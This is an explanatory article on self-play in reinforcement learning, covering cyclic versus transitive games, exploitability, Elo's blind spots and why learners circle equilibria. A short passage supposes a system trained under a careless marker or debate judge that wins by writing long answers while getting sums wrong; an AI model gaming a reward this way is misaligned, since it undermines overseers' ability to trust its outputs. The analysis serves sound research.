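# When self-play produces real progress and when it only cycles through strategies

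## What self-play is, and four meanings of progress

Self-play trains an AI system against opponents, or on problems, that come from copies of itself, its earlier versions or rivals trained alongside it. Researchers mostly use it with reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned a high reward. In a board game, the reward can be the result of the game. Self-play sometimes produces a player stronger than every version before it, but sometimes each version beats only the last one, and after long training the system returns to a style of play it had abandoned. These cases are hard to tell apart because "stronger" can mean several things, and a system can improve in one sense while getting worse in another.

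### The loop

In the simplest form of self-play, the current version of a network plays a batch of games against a copy of itself. The rules determine who won, and the winner scores, say, +1 and the loser −1. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network so that the choices that led to wins become more likely. The adjusted network plays both sides in the next batch. Every so often, the developers save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint.

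Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, compress the loop into one line:

$$v_{t+1} \leftarrow \text{oracle}(v_t, \phi_{v_t})$$

Here $v_t$ is the version at step $t$, $\phi_{v_t}$ is the objective "score well against $v_t$", and the oracle is any learning procedure that returns a version that does better on that objective. The line doesn't include any version before $v_t$. Self-play therefore assumes that whatever beats the latest version also beats the older ones, and Balduzzi and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.

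Self-play has many variants. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes several that draw the opponent from saved checkpoints instead of always using the newest one. In games with unequal roles, such as a penalty shootout, two networks train side by side.

Much of the attraction lies in the opponent's strength. A beginner who only ever meets a grandmaster loses every game and gets no hint of which moves were less bad. A player far above its opponent has the mirror-image problem, since it wins whatever it does. A copy is always about as good as the learner. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, call this a "perfect curriculum", and in their experiments simulated bodies learned to tackle, duck and fool opponents in games with very simple rules. (The curriculum did need a push at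 the start. A body that cannot stand up almost never wins by accident, so for roughly the first 10–15% of training they also paid the bodies for things like walking.)

In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, one kind of learner trained against its own current version and then won 32.5% of its games against Smart, a fixed, hand-written player. The same kind of learner trained only against Smart won 29.9%. The gap is small, but the second learner should have had an advantage because it had practised against the opponent used in the test.

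The other attraction of self-play is that it needs no human examples. The games are the training data, and more computing produces more of them. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which one randomly initialised network writes small programs, a second learns to predict their output, and neither trains on any text, image or recording from the outside world.

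### Rock-paper-scissors as a measuring device

In game theory, a strategy is a rule for how to play in every situation that could come up. Even an intricate trained network counts as one strategy, because it assigns a move (or probabilities over moves) to every position. Self-play thus produces a sequence of strategies, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to show what can happen in such a sequence.

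The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain equals the other's loss. Its payoff table lists what the player choosing the row earns against the player choosing the column.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers draw up the same kind of table for trained systems, with checkpoints as the rows and columns and average results in the cells.

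A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. A mixed strategy chooses moves at random with set probabilities, such as rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the only Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. Every reply to that mixture earns 0 on average, so neither player gains by switching, whereas any other mixture loses on average to some reply.

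In a symmetric zero-sum game, where both players face the same options and payoffs, an equilibrium strategy beats or ties every other strategy on average, but it may not win by much. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time averages 0 per round against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win 1 per round.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. In the form used by *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023), it is what the best possible opponent earns against the strategy, minus what that opponent would earn at equilibrium:

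$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_{\tau}\, u(\tau, \sigma) - v$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strategy being tested, $u(\tau, \sigma)$ is the average payoff of an opponent who plays $\tau$ against it, and $v$ is the opponent's equilibrium payoff, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. Only the three pure replies need to be checked, because a mixed reply earns a weighted average of their payoffs and so cannot earn more than the best of them.

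| Strategy under test | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| ½ rock, ¼ paper, ¼ scissors | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| ⅓ each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, paper wins half the time (against rock), ties a quarter of the time and loses a quarter of the time (to scissors), so its average score is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

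Published figures do not all follow this convention. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) adds up what each player could gain by deviating. It calls this sum NashConv and notes that papers on two-player zero-sum games often call it exploitability too. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages these gains over the two players. If both players always choose rock, the sum is 2 and the average is 1.

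The bigger problem is that nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a large game. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, and finding an exact best response means going through all of them. The usual workaround is to freeze the strategy and train an adversary solely to defeat it. Whatever the adversary wins above the equilibrium payoff is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better adversary might win more. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied this method to the fighting game Street Fighter and found that existing competitive training methods had trouble producing robust players.

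Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, tested the workaround on Leduc poker, a toy version small enough to compute the exact answer. Their trained adversary won about 93% as much as a perfect one would have. The player it attacked lost only 0.72 points a game to an opponent close to equilibrium, which looks like moderate weakness. But a perfect adversary would have won about 2.39 points a game from it (averaged over the two seats), slightly more than from a player choosing at random, so by exploitability, training had made it no better than random.

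### Four things "better" can mean

The win rate against the training partner is the number developers see most readily during self-play, but it is a poor measure of progress. Two equally matched players each win about half their games whether both are improving or both are getting worse. *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) reports a case of the second kind in a small two-player game about claiming squares on a grid. After 8,000 games of training, one of the two co-trained players beat a player that moved at random 73.5% of the time. After 12,000 games, it won only 21.6% of the time against the random player, although its win rate against its partner had stayed near 50% throughout. This was one run of one small game, so we can't infer how common such collapses are, but it shows that one can happen without appearing in the usual training curve. Singh describes the two players as having reached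 a Nash equilibrium between narrow strategies, but this can't be an equilibrium of the win-or-lose game itself, because an equilibrium strategy in that game would at least break even against a random opponent.

So any claim of progress has to come with an answer to "against whom?" Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, made this point about artificial evolution, where populations of simulated creatures compete and the winners reproduce. Miconi separates local progress (the newcomer does better than its ancestors against current opponents), historical progress (against all opponents met so far) and global progress (against all possible opponents). For self-play it helps to sharpen these a little and to add a fourth sense, which looks beyond opponents altogether:

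1. The new version beats its predecessor.
2. The new version beats all its predecessors.
3. The new version is harder to exploit, by any opponent whatever.
4. The new version is better at a task we care about, measured outside the game.

The sharper definition matters most for the third meaning, global progress. Miconi usually uses this term for a higher average score over all possible opponents, whereas exploitability measures only the result against the opponent that does best against the strategy. To show how far the two can differ, Miconi imagines a strategy A that defeats everybody except Z, where Z defeats nobody except A. A has a very high average score but loses to any opponent who has found Z. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) reports a similar case with simulated robots, in which one predator caught most prey, but a particular prey that moved back and forth made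 it spin in place without catching anything. The worst case is the more important measure when someone has a motive to look for it.

Exploitability is a harsh measure, though. Suppose each player names a whole number from 1 to 100 and the higher number wins. A system that climbs from 1 to 99 defeats more and more opponents, but its exploitability is 1 at every step because 100 always beats it. Timbers and colleagues note that in chess, a strong player with one refutable line of play and a player who always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs to find the weakness.

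### Why none of them guarantees the next

A version that beats its predecessor may still lose to earlier versions. Suppose the first version always plays rock, the second paper and the third scissors. Each beats the one before, but the third loses to the first, and the next version, chosen to beat scissors, plays rock again. This also happens in living things. *Experimental Evolution*, a commentary on work by Buskirk and colleagues, reports that they found types replacing one another in this circular way within a single evolutionary lineage. Trained systems often fall between this kind of cycle and steady improvement over all earlier versions. In the results table of *ShuttleArena* (2026), which concerns simulated badminton, later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, with exceptions scattered throughout.

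Beating every predecessor does not imply lower exploitability either. If the first version plays the mixture from the middle row of the table above, half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors, its exploitability is 0.25. The best response is to always play paper, so a learner that optimises perfectly switches to that. The new version beats its only predecessor by 0.25 a round, but its exploitability rises to 1 because scissors now wins every time.

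Adding past opponents to training does not remove the problem. Miconi recounts an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which simulated predators and prey evolved either against current opponents alone or against an archive of past champions as well. Creatures evolved with the archive became more reliable at defeating their own ancestors, as intended, but in some conditions they lost to creatures evolved without it. An archive contains only opponents that have already appeared, so it may lack the strategy that would beat the creatures trained on it. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* therefore tests its robots against unfamiliar opponents from separate training runs. Those opponents are still only a sample, and an adversary searching for weaknesses could find a more damaging strategy.

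Progress in a later sense on the list does not guarantee progress in an earlier one either. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches from always playing rock to playing each move a third of the time lowers its exploitability from 1 to 0, but only ties with its predecessor on average.

A strategy that nobody can exploit is not necessarily useful. Suppose two players each answer an arithmetic question, and a careless marker gives the point to the longer answer, up to a limit of 500 words. Writing exactly 500 words is unbeatable, with an exploitability of 0. A system that learns to do this has solved the game but may get every sum wrong. The training would not have failed, because the game rewards length rather than correct answers.

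Cowsik and colleagues met a version of this while designing their program-writing network. They first considered rewarding it for output that the other network found hard to predict, and saw that random bytes would satisfy such a reward perfectly while teaching nothing. They rewarded it instead for output that extended what the other network had recently been learning. Their test of success also lies outside the game: how well the predicting network, with no further training, predicts real text, images, speech and music. Its errors there fell steadily as they spent more computing on self-play. (The separation isn't perfect, since they used real text and DNA to choose some training settings, though never to train the networks.)

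The problem with the careless marker also arises, more seriously, in AI debate, a proposed method of overseeing AI. Two systems argue against each other before a judge, and the judge's verdict determines their reward. Debate helps with oversight only if self-play leads to more correct verdicts. Showing that a debater beats all its earlier versions, or that no opponent can beat it, would not establish this.

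## When beating your predecessor makes you better: transitive and cyclic games

Whether a system that keeps beating its last version also improves against everyone else depends largely on the game. Balduzzi and colleagues make this precise by treating a game as a function $\phi$ that takes two players and returns a number. The number is positive if the first player wins on average, negative if it loses and zero if they tie. The one requirement is that swapping the players flips the sign:

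$$\phi(v, w) = -\phi(w, v)$$

Mathematicians call such a function antisymmetric. It can describe any symmetric two-player zero-sum game, with trained networks as the players. Its value can be a points margin, the win probability minus one half, or the log odds of winning.

A small invented game is enough to show most of what can happen. Each player has a rating $r$, which stands for general skill, and one of three styles: rock, paper or scissors. The margin of victory is the gap in ratings, plus a bonus $c$ if the player's style beats the opponent's, or minus $c$ if it loses to it:

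$$\phi(v, w) = r_v - r_w + c \cdot s(v, w)$$

Here $s$ is 1, −1 or 0, depending on whether $v$'s style beats, loses to or matches $w$'s.

### Skill without style

When $c$ is 0, every result is the difference between the two players' ratings, and Balduzzi and colleagues call such a game transitive. The usual definition of transitive requires only that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Theirs also requires the margins to add up, so if A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 3, then A must beat C by 5. "Additive" is a clearer name for this stricter property.

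In an additive game, a new version can beat its predecessor only by having a higher rating, and a higher rating improves its result against every opponent. Each point of rating gained also lowers exploitability by one point, because if the highest possible rating is $R$, the best opponent beats a player rated $r$ by $R - r$. The first three meanings of progress therefore coincide, although training may still stall before it reaches $R$.

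Self-play isn't even necessary here. The player that does best against one opponent does best against all of them, so a fixed training partner would do. The case for using a copy comes from a slightly wider class, the monotonic games, in which the result is some increasing function of the rating gap. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, assumes a game of this kind:

$$P(v \text{ beats } w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (r_v - r_w)}}$$

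On the usual chess rating scale, a 400-point lead gives a player odds of 10 to 1. Against an equal opponent, gaining 10 points raises a player's expected score from 50% to about 51.4%. Against an opponent 800 points weaker, the same gain raises it from 99.01% to 99.06%. A learning algorithm can hardly detect that difference, so it learns more from a well-matched opponent.

Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats the latest version also beats the older ones. This is true in additive and monotonic games, where the higher-rated agent wins every match. The basic training loop doesn't test whether it is true of the game being played.

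### Style without skill

If every player has the same rating and $c$ is positive, the game becomes rock-paper-scissors with a stake of $c$. Balduzzi and colleagues define a game as cyclic if every player's average result against all players is zero, so that wins against some opponents exactly offset losses to others. No player in such a game is better than any other on average, so improvement can only be defined relative to a particular opponent.

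Their main example, the disc game, has infinitely many styles. Each player is a point $(v_1, v_2)$ inside a circle, and the payoff is

$$\phi(v, w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

Geometrically, this is the product of $v$'s distance from the centre, $w$'s distance from the centre, and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from $v$ to $w$. A player beats everyone who lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three players spaced evenly round the circle form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Their winning margins shrink as they move towards the centre, and a player at the centre ties with everyone.

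Suppose the circle has radius 1 and a learner always finds the best response to its latest version. The best response lies on the rim, a quarter turn clockwise from the opponent, and wins by 1, the largest margin the game allows. Version 2 beats version 1 by 1. Version 3 is opposite version 1 and only ties with it. Version 4 loses to version 1 by 1. Version 5 is the same as version 1, even though each version beat the one before it.

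### Skill and style together

Most games have both transitive and cyclic parts. In this example, version 1 plays rock and has a rating of 0, version 2 plays paper and has a rating of 1, version 3 plays scissors and has a rating of 2, and $c = 3$. Each cell gives the row player's margin over the column player.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** (rock, 0) | 0 | −4 | 1 | −1 |
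| **Version 2** (paper, 1) | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| **Version 3** (scissors, 2) | −1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Each new version beats the last by four points, one from skill and three from style. Version 3 gains two points on skill against version 1 but loses three on style, so it loses by one point.

Skill has risen with each version so far, but it doesn't have to. The learner is rewarded for its total margin, and switching to the right style adds 3 to that margin, while a point of skill adds 1. The next version could play rock with a rating of 0, making it identical to version 1, and still beat version 3. Even with a rating of −0.5, it would win by 0.5, although it would do worse than version 1 against every opponent. At each switch of style, a learner can lose almost three points of skill and still beat its predecessor.

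With $c = 1$ and the same three versions, the cycle disappears. Version 2 beats version 1 by 2, version 3 beats version 2 by 2, and version 3 beats version 1 by 1. A version whose lead in skill is larger than $c$ wins whatever its opponent's style. But this result depends on how fast the versions improve as well as on the game. If their ratings were 0, 0.4 and 0.8, version 3 would lose to version 1 by 0.2. A learner whose gains shrink during training could therefore improve for a long time and then start to cycle, even though the rules stay the same.

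The invented game was built as a sum of skill and style, but Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every antisymmetric game splits in the same way, into an additive part and a cyclic part. The proof is short. Take a player's rating $f(v)$ to be its average result against all players:

$$\phi(v, w) = \underbrace{f(v) - f(w)}_{\text{additive part}} + \underbrace{\phi(v, w) - f(v) + f(w)}_{\text{the rest}}$$

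To prove that the rest is cyclic, we must show that it averages to zero over all opponents $w$. The first term, $\phi(v, w)$, averages to $f(v)$ by definition, and the second term cancels it. The last term averages to zero because, over the whole pool, each player's win is another's loss. The split is unique because a game that is both additive and cyclic must be zero everywhere.

The averages in the table above are −1, 0 and 1, with the same gaps as the original ratings of 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting these gaps from the table leaves the style bonus, which is 3 or −3 in every match between different versions.

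A player's average depends on who is in the pool, so the theorem does not mean that each player has one true rating. Balduzzi and colleagues consider rock-paper-scissors with a second copy of scissors added. Rock now beats two opponents, so its average rises to 0.25, while paper's falls to −0.25, even though the game and the players' abilities haven't changed.

A game can also have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. With $c = 1$, the three versions have a clear order, so the game is transitive. But it isn't additive, because the margins between successive versions are 2 and 2, which add up to 4, while the margin between the first and last is 1. The cyclic part is therefore not zero.

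### What a single rating hides

Developers often track self-play with a curve of Elo ratings. After each game, the Elo system moves points from the loser to the winner, and it moves more points if the result was surprising. Because each player has only one rating, the system cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In pure rock-paper-scissors, the best it can do is rate all three styles equally and predict a 50% score in every match.

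In the mixed game with $c = 3$, a single rating is more misleading. If the margins are logarithms of odds, a margin of 4 means winning about 98% of games, and version 3 wins only 27% of its games against version 1. If all three versions play each other equally often, their Elo ratings settle about 60 points apart, rising from version 1 to version 3. That puts version 3 about 120 points above version 1, a gap that implies it should win two out of three games between them.

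The problem gets worse if each version plays only its predecessor. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever a game is not additive in log odds, the final ratings depend on who plays whom. Their proof uses pools in which only one path of matches connects any two players, so the difference between two players' ratings is the sum of the margins along that path. The three versions would then be rated 0, about 695 and about 1,390. If version 4 is identical to version 1, it beats version 3 by a margin of 1 and is rated about 1,560, even though version 1 is rated 0. Another cycle would add about 1,560 more. The Elo curve of a system that only cycles through strategies can therefore rise for as long as training continues.

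Elo can also misrank players when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) gives a family of three-player examples. In one, player A wins 55% of its games against each of B and C, while B wins 95% of its games against C. A is the best player head-to-head, but Elo ranks B first if all pairs play equally often. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) explains that under such matchmaking, and with enough games, Elo orders players by average win rate. B averages 70% (45% against A and 95% against C), and A averages 55%. A developer who kept only the checkpoint with the highest Elo would keep B and discard A, which beats B more often than not.

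It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Tang and colleagues tested Elo's model on eight sets of real results, including chess, Go, StarCraft, tennis and Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two language models. They fitted ratings on half of the games and checked whether those ratings gave extra help in predicting the other half, which would not happen if the model were right. The model failed this test on all eight sets. This doesn't establish that the games contain cycles, since the model would also fail if skill changed over time or if margins weren't additive.

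On seven of the eight (though only narrowly on Chatbot Arena), Elo or a close variant predicted results better than systems that allow for cycles. Tang and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, because a system with more numbers per player needs more games to estimate them, and most pairs of human players never meet. For Hearthstone, with 27 types of card deck and about 4,600 games for each, the more flexible systems did slightly better. Checkpoints are more like the Hearthstone decks than like the members of a chess site, because there are few of them and a developer can make them play as many games as the budget allows.

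### Playing every checkpoint against every other

The alternative to a rating curve is a full table of matches. Twenty checkpoints make 190 pairings. If the checkpoints run from oldest to newest, steady improvement shows up as wins for the newer player in every pairing, whereas a cycle shows up as losses to much older versions. The averages of the rows give the additive part of the game, and what remains after subtracting their differences gives the cyclic part. (The units matter. Win rates cannot exceed 100%, so even a perfect Elo game has a small cyclic part if the cells hold win rates instead of log odds.)

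If every pair has played and no pair has tied, you can check for cycles by looking only for cycles of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

How far to trust such a ring depends on how many games each pair played. In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games, on xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and report that three successive checkpoints formed a ring, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. (Their text assigns the 63% to the wrong pair, which would mean that two players each beat the other.) Each pair played at least 100 games. With 100 games, chance alone typically moves a win rate by about five percentage points, so the 54% could easily come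 from a pair that is even or ordered the other way, in which case there is no ring. A few thousand games between that pair would have settled the matter.

### Cycles in human chess and xiangqi

Human games offer far more players than any training run. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used games from two online chess sites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They describe a collection of over a billion games, though they sampled 120,000 a month from Lichess. Since most pairs of people never play each other, they grouped players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as one player. They then tabulated the average score of each band against the others, giving both colours equal weight.

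They measured non-transitivity in two ways. First, they counted the three-way rings that pass through each band. Second, they sorted the bands into clusters and measured the clusters' sizes. To do this, they computed a Nash equilibrium of the whole table, grouped the bands it uses into a first cluster, and repeated the process with the remaining bands. A band alone in its cluster beats or ties every band not already in an earlier cluster, while a large cluster means that many bands counter one another. In every year they examined and on both sites, both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and fell towards beginners and experts. This pattern fits a theory that the space of strategies in many games is shaped like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at the ends.

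Li and colleagues applied the same method to over 10,000 human games of xiangqi from the site PlayOK, and again found the most non-transitivity at middling ratings. They had much less data, however. If the ratings were split into 50 bands, there would be 1,225 pairings of different bands, with about eight games for each.

The method itself could produce part of this pattern. Where two bands had no games against each other, both teams filled the cell with the score that Elo's formula predicts. These cells can never form a ring among themselves, and they are most common at the extremes, where there are few players. In the middle, the cells hold real results between bands of nearly equal strength, so a little bad luck can reverse one and create a ring. Bands at either end also have close neighbours on only one side, which gives them fewer chances to join a ring by accident. Sanjaya and colleagues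 note that non-transitivity peaks where most players are, and suggest that it may be why people get stuck at those ratings. But the peak could also come from the larger number of real results there. Running the same steps on simulated players who follow Elo's formula exactly would show how large a peak chance alone produces.

Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players instead of bands. Their method gives each player two numbers, roughly strength and consistency. A more consistent player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones more reliably. They fitted it to 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. Among pairs with more than 80 games against each other, the fitted players formed a single order with no cycles. Tournament results from StarCraft II, a strategy game with hidden information, were less cleanly ordered,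 even among pairs with more than 200 games.

The chess result is compatible with a peak at 1300–1700, because these players are far above that range. But the result rules out less than the paper's title suggests. The two-number model captures only the largest component of the results, and Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one component can be transitive. Any others are cyclic, so smaller cycles could remain in the part the model leaves out.

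### Opponents missing from the table

Even a perfect table covers only the players in it. Someone who has seen rock and paper but never scissors would conclude that paper is the better choice. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that any player who appears to be beaten outright may belong to a cycle that includes players nobody has observed. They argue that a finite set of players cannot support strong conclusions about the whole game without further assumptions about it.

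In the disc game, players who all lie within the same half of the disc form a perfect ranking, even though the game is purely cyclic. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the players form a single cycle as soon as their convex hull contains the centre. Adding one player from the other half can therefore turn a perfect ranking into a cycle that includes everyone. Checkpoints from a single training run are especially likely to form a misleading ranking, because each descends from the one before and they may all share habits that a player from outside the run would not.

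A table of results between checkpoints can thus show that a system cycles, if each cell includes enough games. It cannot show that the game has no cycles, because even a version that beats all its ancestors has been tested only against those ancestors.

In the invented game with $c = 1$, version 3 beats both its predecessors, and the table of results contains no ring. But a rock player it has never played, rated only 1.5, beats it by 0.5 despite being less skilled. If 2 is the highest possible rating, version 3 has no skill left to gain, yet a rock player also rated 2 beats it by 1, so its exploitability is 1. A player rated 2 who picks one of the three styles at random with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

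## Why learning players circle an equilibrium, and how they can be made to reach it

In a game with a strong cyclic part, the equilibrium is usually a mixture of moves. Learners that go after the next win tend to circle it without settling on it. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always choose the best reply to each other's last move never stop changing moves.

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019) used randomly generated payoff tables to study how typical this failure to converge is. They found that cycles of best replies predicted when six well-known learning rules would fail to converge. The more complicated and competitive the games were, the more these cycles dominated.

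### Replying to the whole record

The oldest remedy is fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951. Each player counts how often the opponent has made each move and plays the best reply to those frequencies. In self-play, this means training against the average of all earlier versions of the player.

In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Wang (2025) works through rock-paper-scissors when both players break ties between equally good moves in the order rock, paper, scissors. They play rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times and rock seven times, with each run two rounds longer than the last.

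| Rounds so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.222 | 7 rocks |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 | 61 rocks |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.002 | 601 rocks |

The frequencies of each move approach a third, but the moves never become random. In every round each player makes one move with certainty, so the strategy used in that round has an exploitability of 1. After 90,000 rounds, an outsider who knew the schedule could win the next 601 rounds by playing paper.

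Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability after $t$ rounds falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that this rate holds for all zero-sum games. Robinson's proof guarantees only a much slower rate, at which a tenfold cut in a game with ten moves per player could take $10^{18}$ times as many rounds.

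Daskalakis and Pan first disproved Karlin's conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), for players who may break ties in the least helpful way. Wang then built a game with ten moves per player in which no ties occur after the first round and exploitability falls only as $t^{-1/3}$. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026), Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono construct, for every whole number $k$ from 2 upwards, a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ moves per player in which exploitability falls as $t^{-1/k}$. Cutting exploitability tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds in the game with 20 moves, and 100 million times as many in the game with 76. They worked with ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

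These games were designed to be slow, so we can't infer from the results how fictitious play performs on an ordinary game. The slowness seems to come from moving in discrete steps. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts that a continuous-time version converges at a rate of $1/t$.

### Small steps go round in circles

Training usually adjusts a neural network a little at a time in whatever direction raises its reward, rather than switching it straight to a best reply. This approach is known as policy gradient. Matching pennies shows where these small steps lead. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let $y$ be the first player's lean towards heads, from −1 for always tails to 1 for always heads, and let $x$ be the second player's. The first player's average payoff is then $xy$. The first player adjusts $y$ to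 raise this payoff, and the second adjusts $x$ to lower it. The only equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$, where both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

If both take a step of size 0.1 at the same moment, the update is

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.1y \qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.1x$$

To see whether this brings them closer to equilibrium, square the new values and add them. The cross terms cancel, which leaves

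$$(x - 0.1y)^2 + (y + 0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2 + y^2)$$

Every step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01, so after 100 steps the players are about 64% further away than at the start. Reducing the step size to 0.01 lowers the factor to 1.0001, which slows the drift but doesn't stop it. With infinitely small steps, the players move in a circle around the equilibrium.

The average fares better. Each change in $x$ is −0.1 times the current $y$, so over $T$ steps the average of $y$ is 10 times the total fall in $x$, divided by $T$. Since $x$ can fall by at most 2 in all, the average of $y$ is at most $20/T$ in size, however wildly $y$ itself swings. (This holds only while the players stay off the edges at −1 and 1. With a fixed step size the spiral eventually reaches them, which is one reason why theorists usually let the steps shrink.)

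*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that circling also occurs in games other than matching pennies. The paper covers a family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader", in which a player favours the moves that would have earned the most so far, but smooths the choice so that it keeps mixing. Fictitious play is the version with no smoothing. The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every move, and it assumes that learning happens in continuous time. From almost every starting point, the players' strategies then return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often.

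The proof uses two facts about a cloud of starting points. Each point records how much better some moves have done than others. First, learning can stretch and bend the cloud but never changes its volume, so the cloud cannot shrink to a single point. Second, a quantity stays constant along each path, like $x^2 + y^2$ on the circle, and this keeps the paths from going off to infinity. Because the cloud keeps its volume and stays in a bounded region, it must eventually pass over places it has already been.

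If every equilibrium leaves out some moves, players gradually drop those moves and circle among the rest. They can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which no player randomizes, which is rare in games with hidden information.

### Why low regret fixes only the average

The same players who circle for ever do very well when measured by regret. A player's regret is how many more points per round the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have scored. Say you play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and lose ten more than you win, while your opponent plays rock 50 times, paper 30 times and scissors 20 times. Always playing paper would have won 50 rounds and lost 20, for a net score of 30, so your regret is $(30 + 10)/100 = 0.4$.

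In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret on both sides puts the average strategies close to equilibrium. Let $\bar u$ be the first player's average payoff, $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ the two players' average strategies, and $\varepsilon$ the most that either regrets. By the definition of regret,

$$\max_p u(p, \bar q) \le \bar u + \varepsilon \qquad \min_q u(\bar p, q) \ge \bar u - \varepsilon$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes $\bar u$ and leaves a gap of at most $2\varepsilon$. The payoff of $\bar p$ against $\bar q$ lies inside that gap, so neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching away from the average strategy. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) gives the same bound for games with hidden cards. The $\bar u$ terms cancel only because the game is zero-sum, which makes the second player's average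 payoff exactly $-\bar u$.

This argument applies to the average strategy, not the latest one. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret can shrink at the fastest known rate while the players' actual strategies keep cycling indefinitely. This matters because developers normally release the latest network. They could in principle release the average instead, by keeping every checkpoint, drawing one at random before each game and using it for the whole game. That takes a lot of storage, and early, weak checkpoints still get picked. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) instead trains a second network to imitate the record of past play, which adds imitation errors.

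In a game with several moves, the average strategy for each situation should weight each version of the player by how often its own choices lead there. A version of a poker player that nearly always folds early rarely reaches the last round of betting, so its habits there should count for little. Averaging the probabilities in each situation without these weights gives the wrong answer.

### Two ways to make the latest strategy converge

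One approach is to look a step ahead. In the extragradient method, both players first work out where an ordinary step would take them, then go back and take the real step using the slopes at that future point. In matching pennies with steps of 0.1, this gives

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.1(y + 0.1x) = 0.99x - 0.1y$$

and, in the same way, $y \leftarrow 0.99y + 0.1x$. The squared distance is now multiplied by $0.99^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.9901$ at each step. A trial step that costs one extra calculation has turned an outward spiral into an inward one, and after 100 steps the distance has fallen by about 39%.

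Optimistic methods get a similar effect with less computation by using the change between the last two slopes to guess the next one. For both kinds of method, there are proofs that the latest strategy converges. But according to *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025), the proofs for optimistic methods often require small step sizes, which make the methods slow, and larger steps can hurt performance in games such as Leduc poker.

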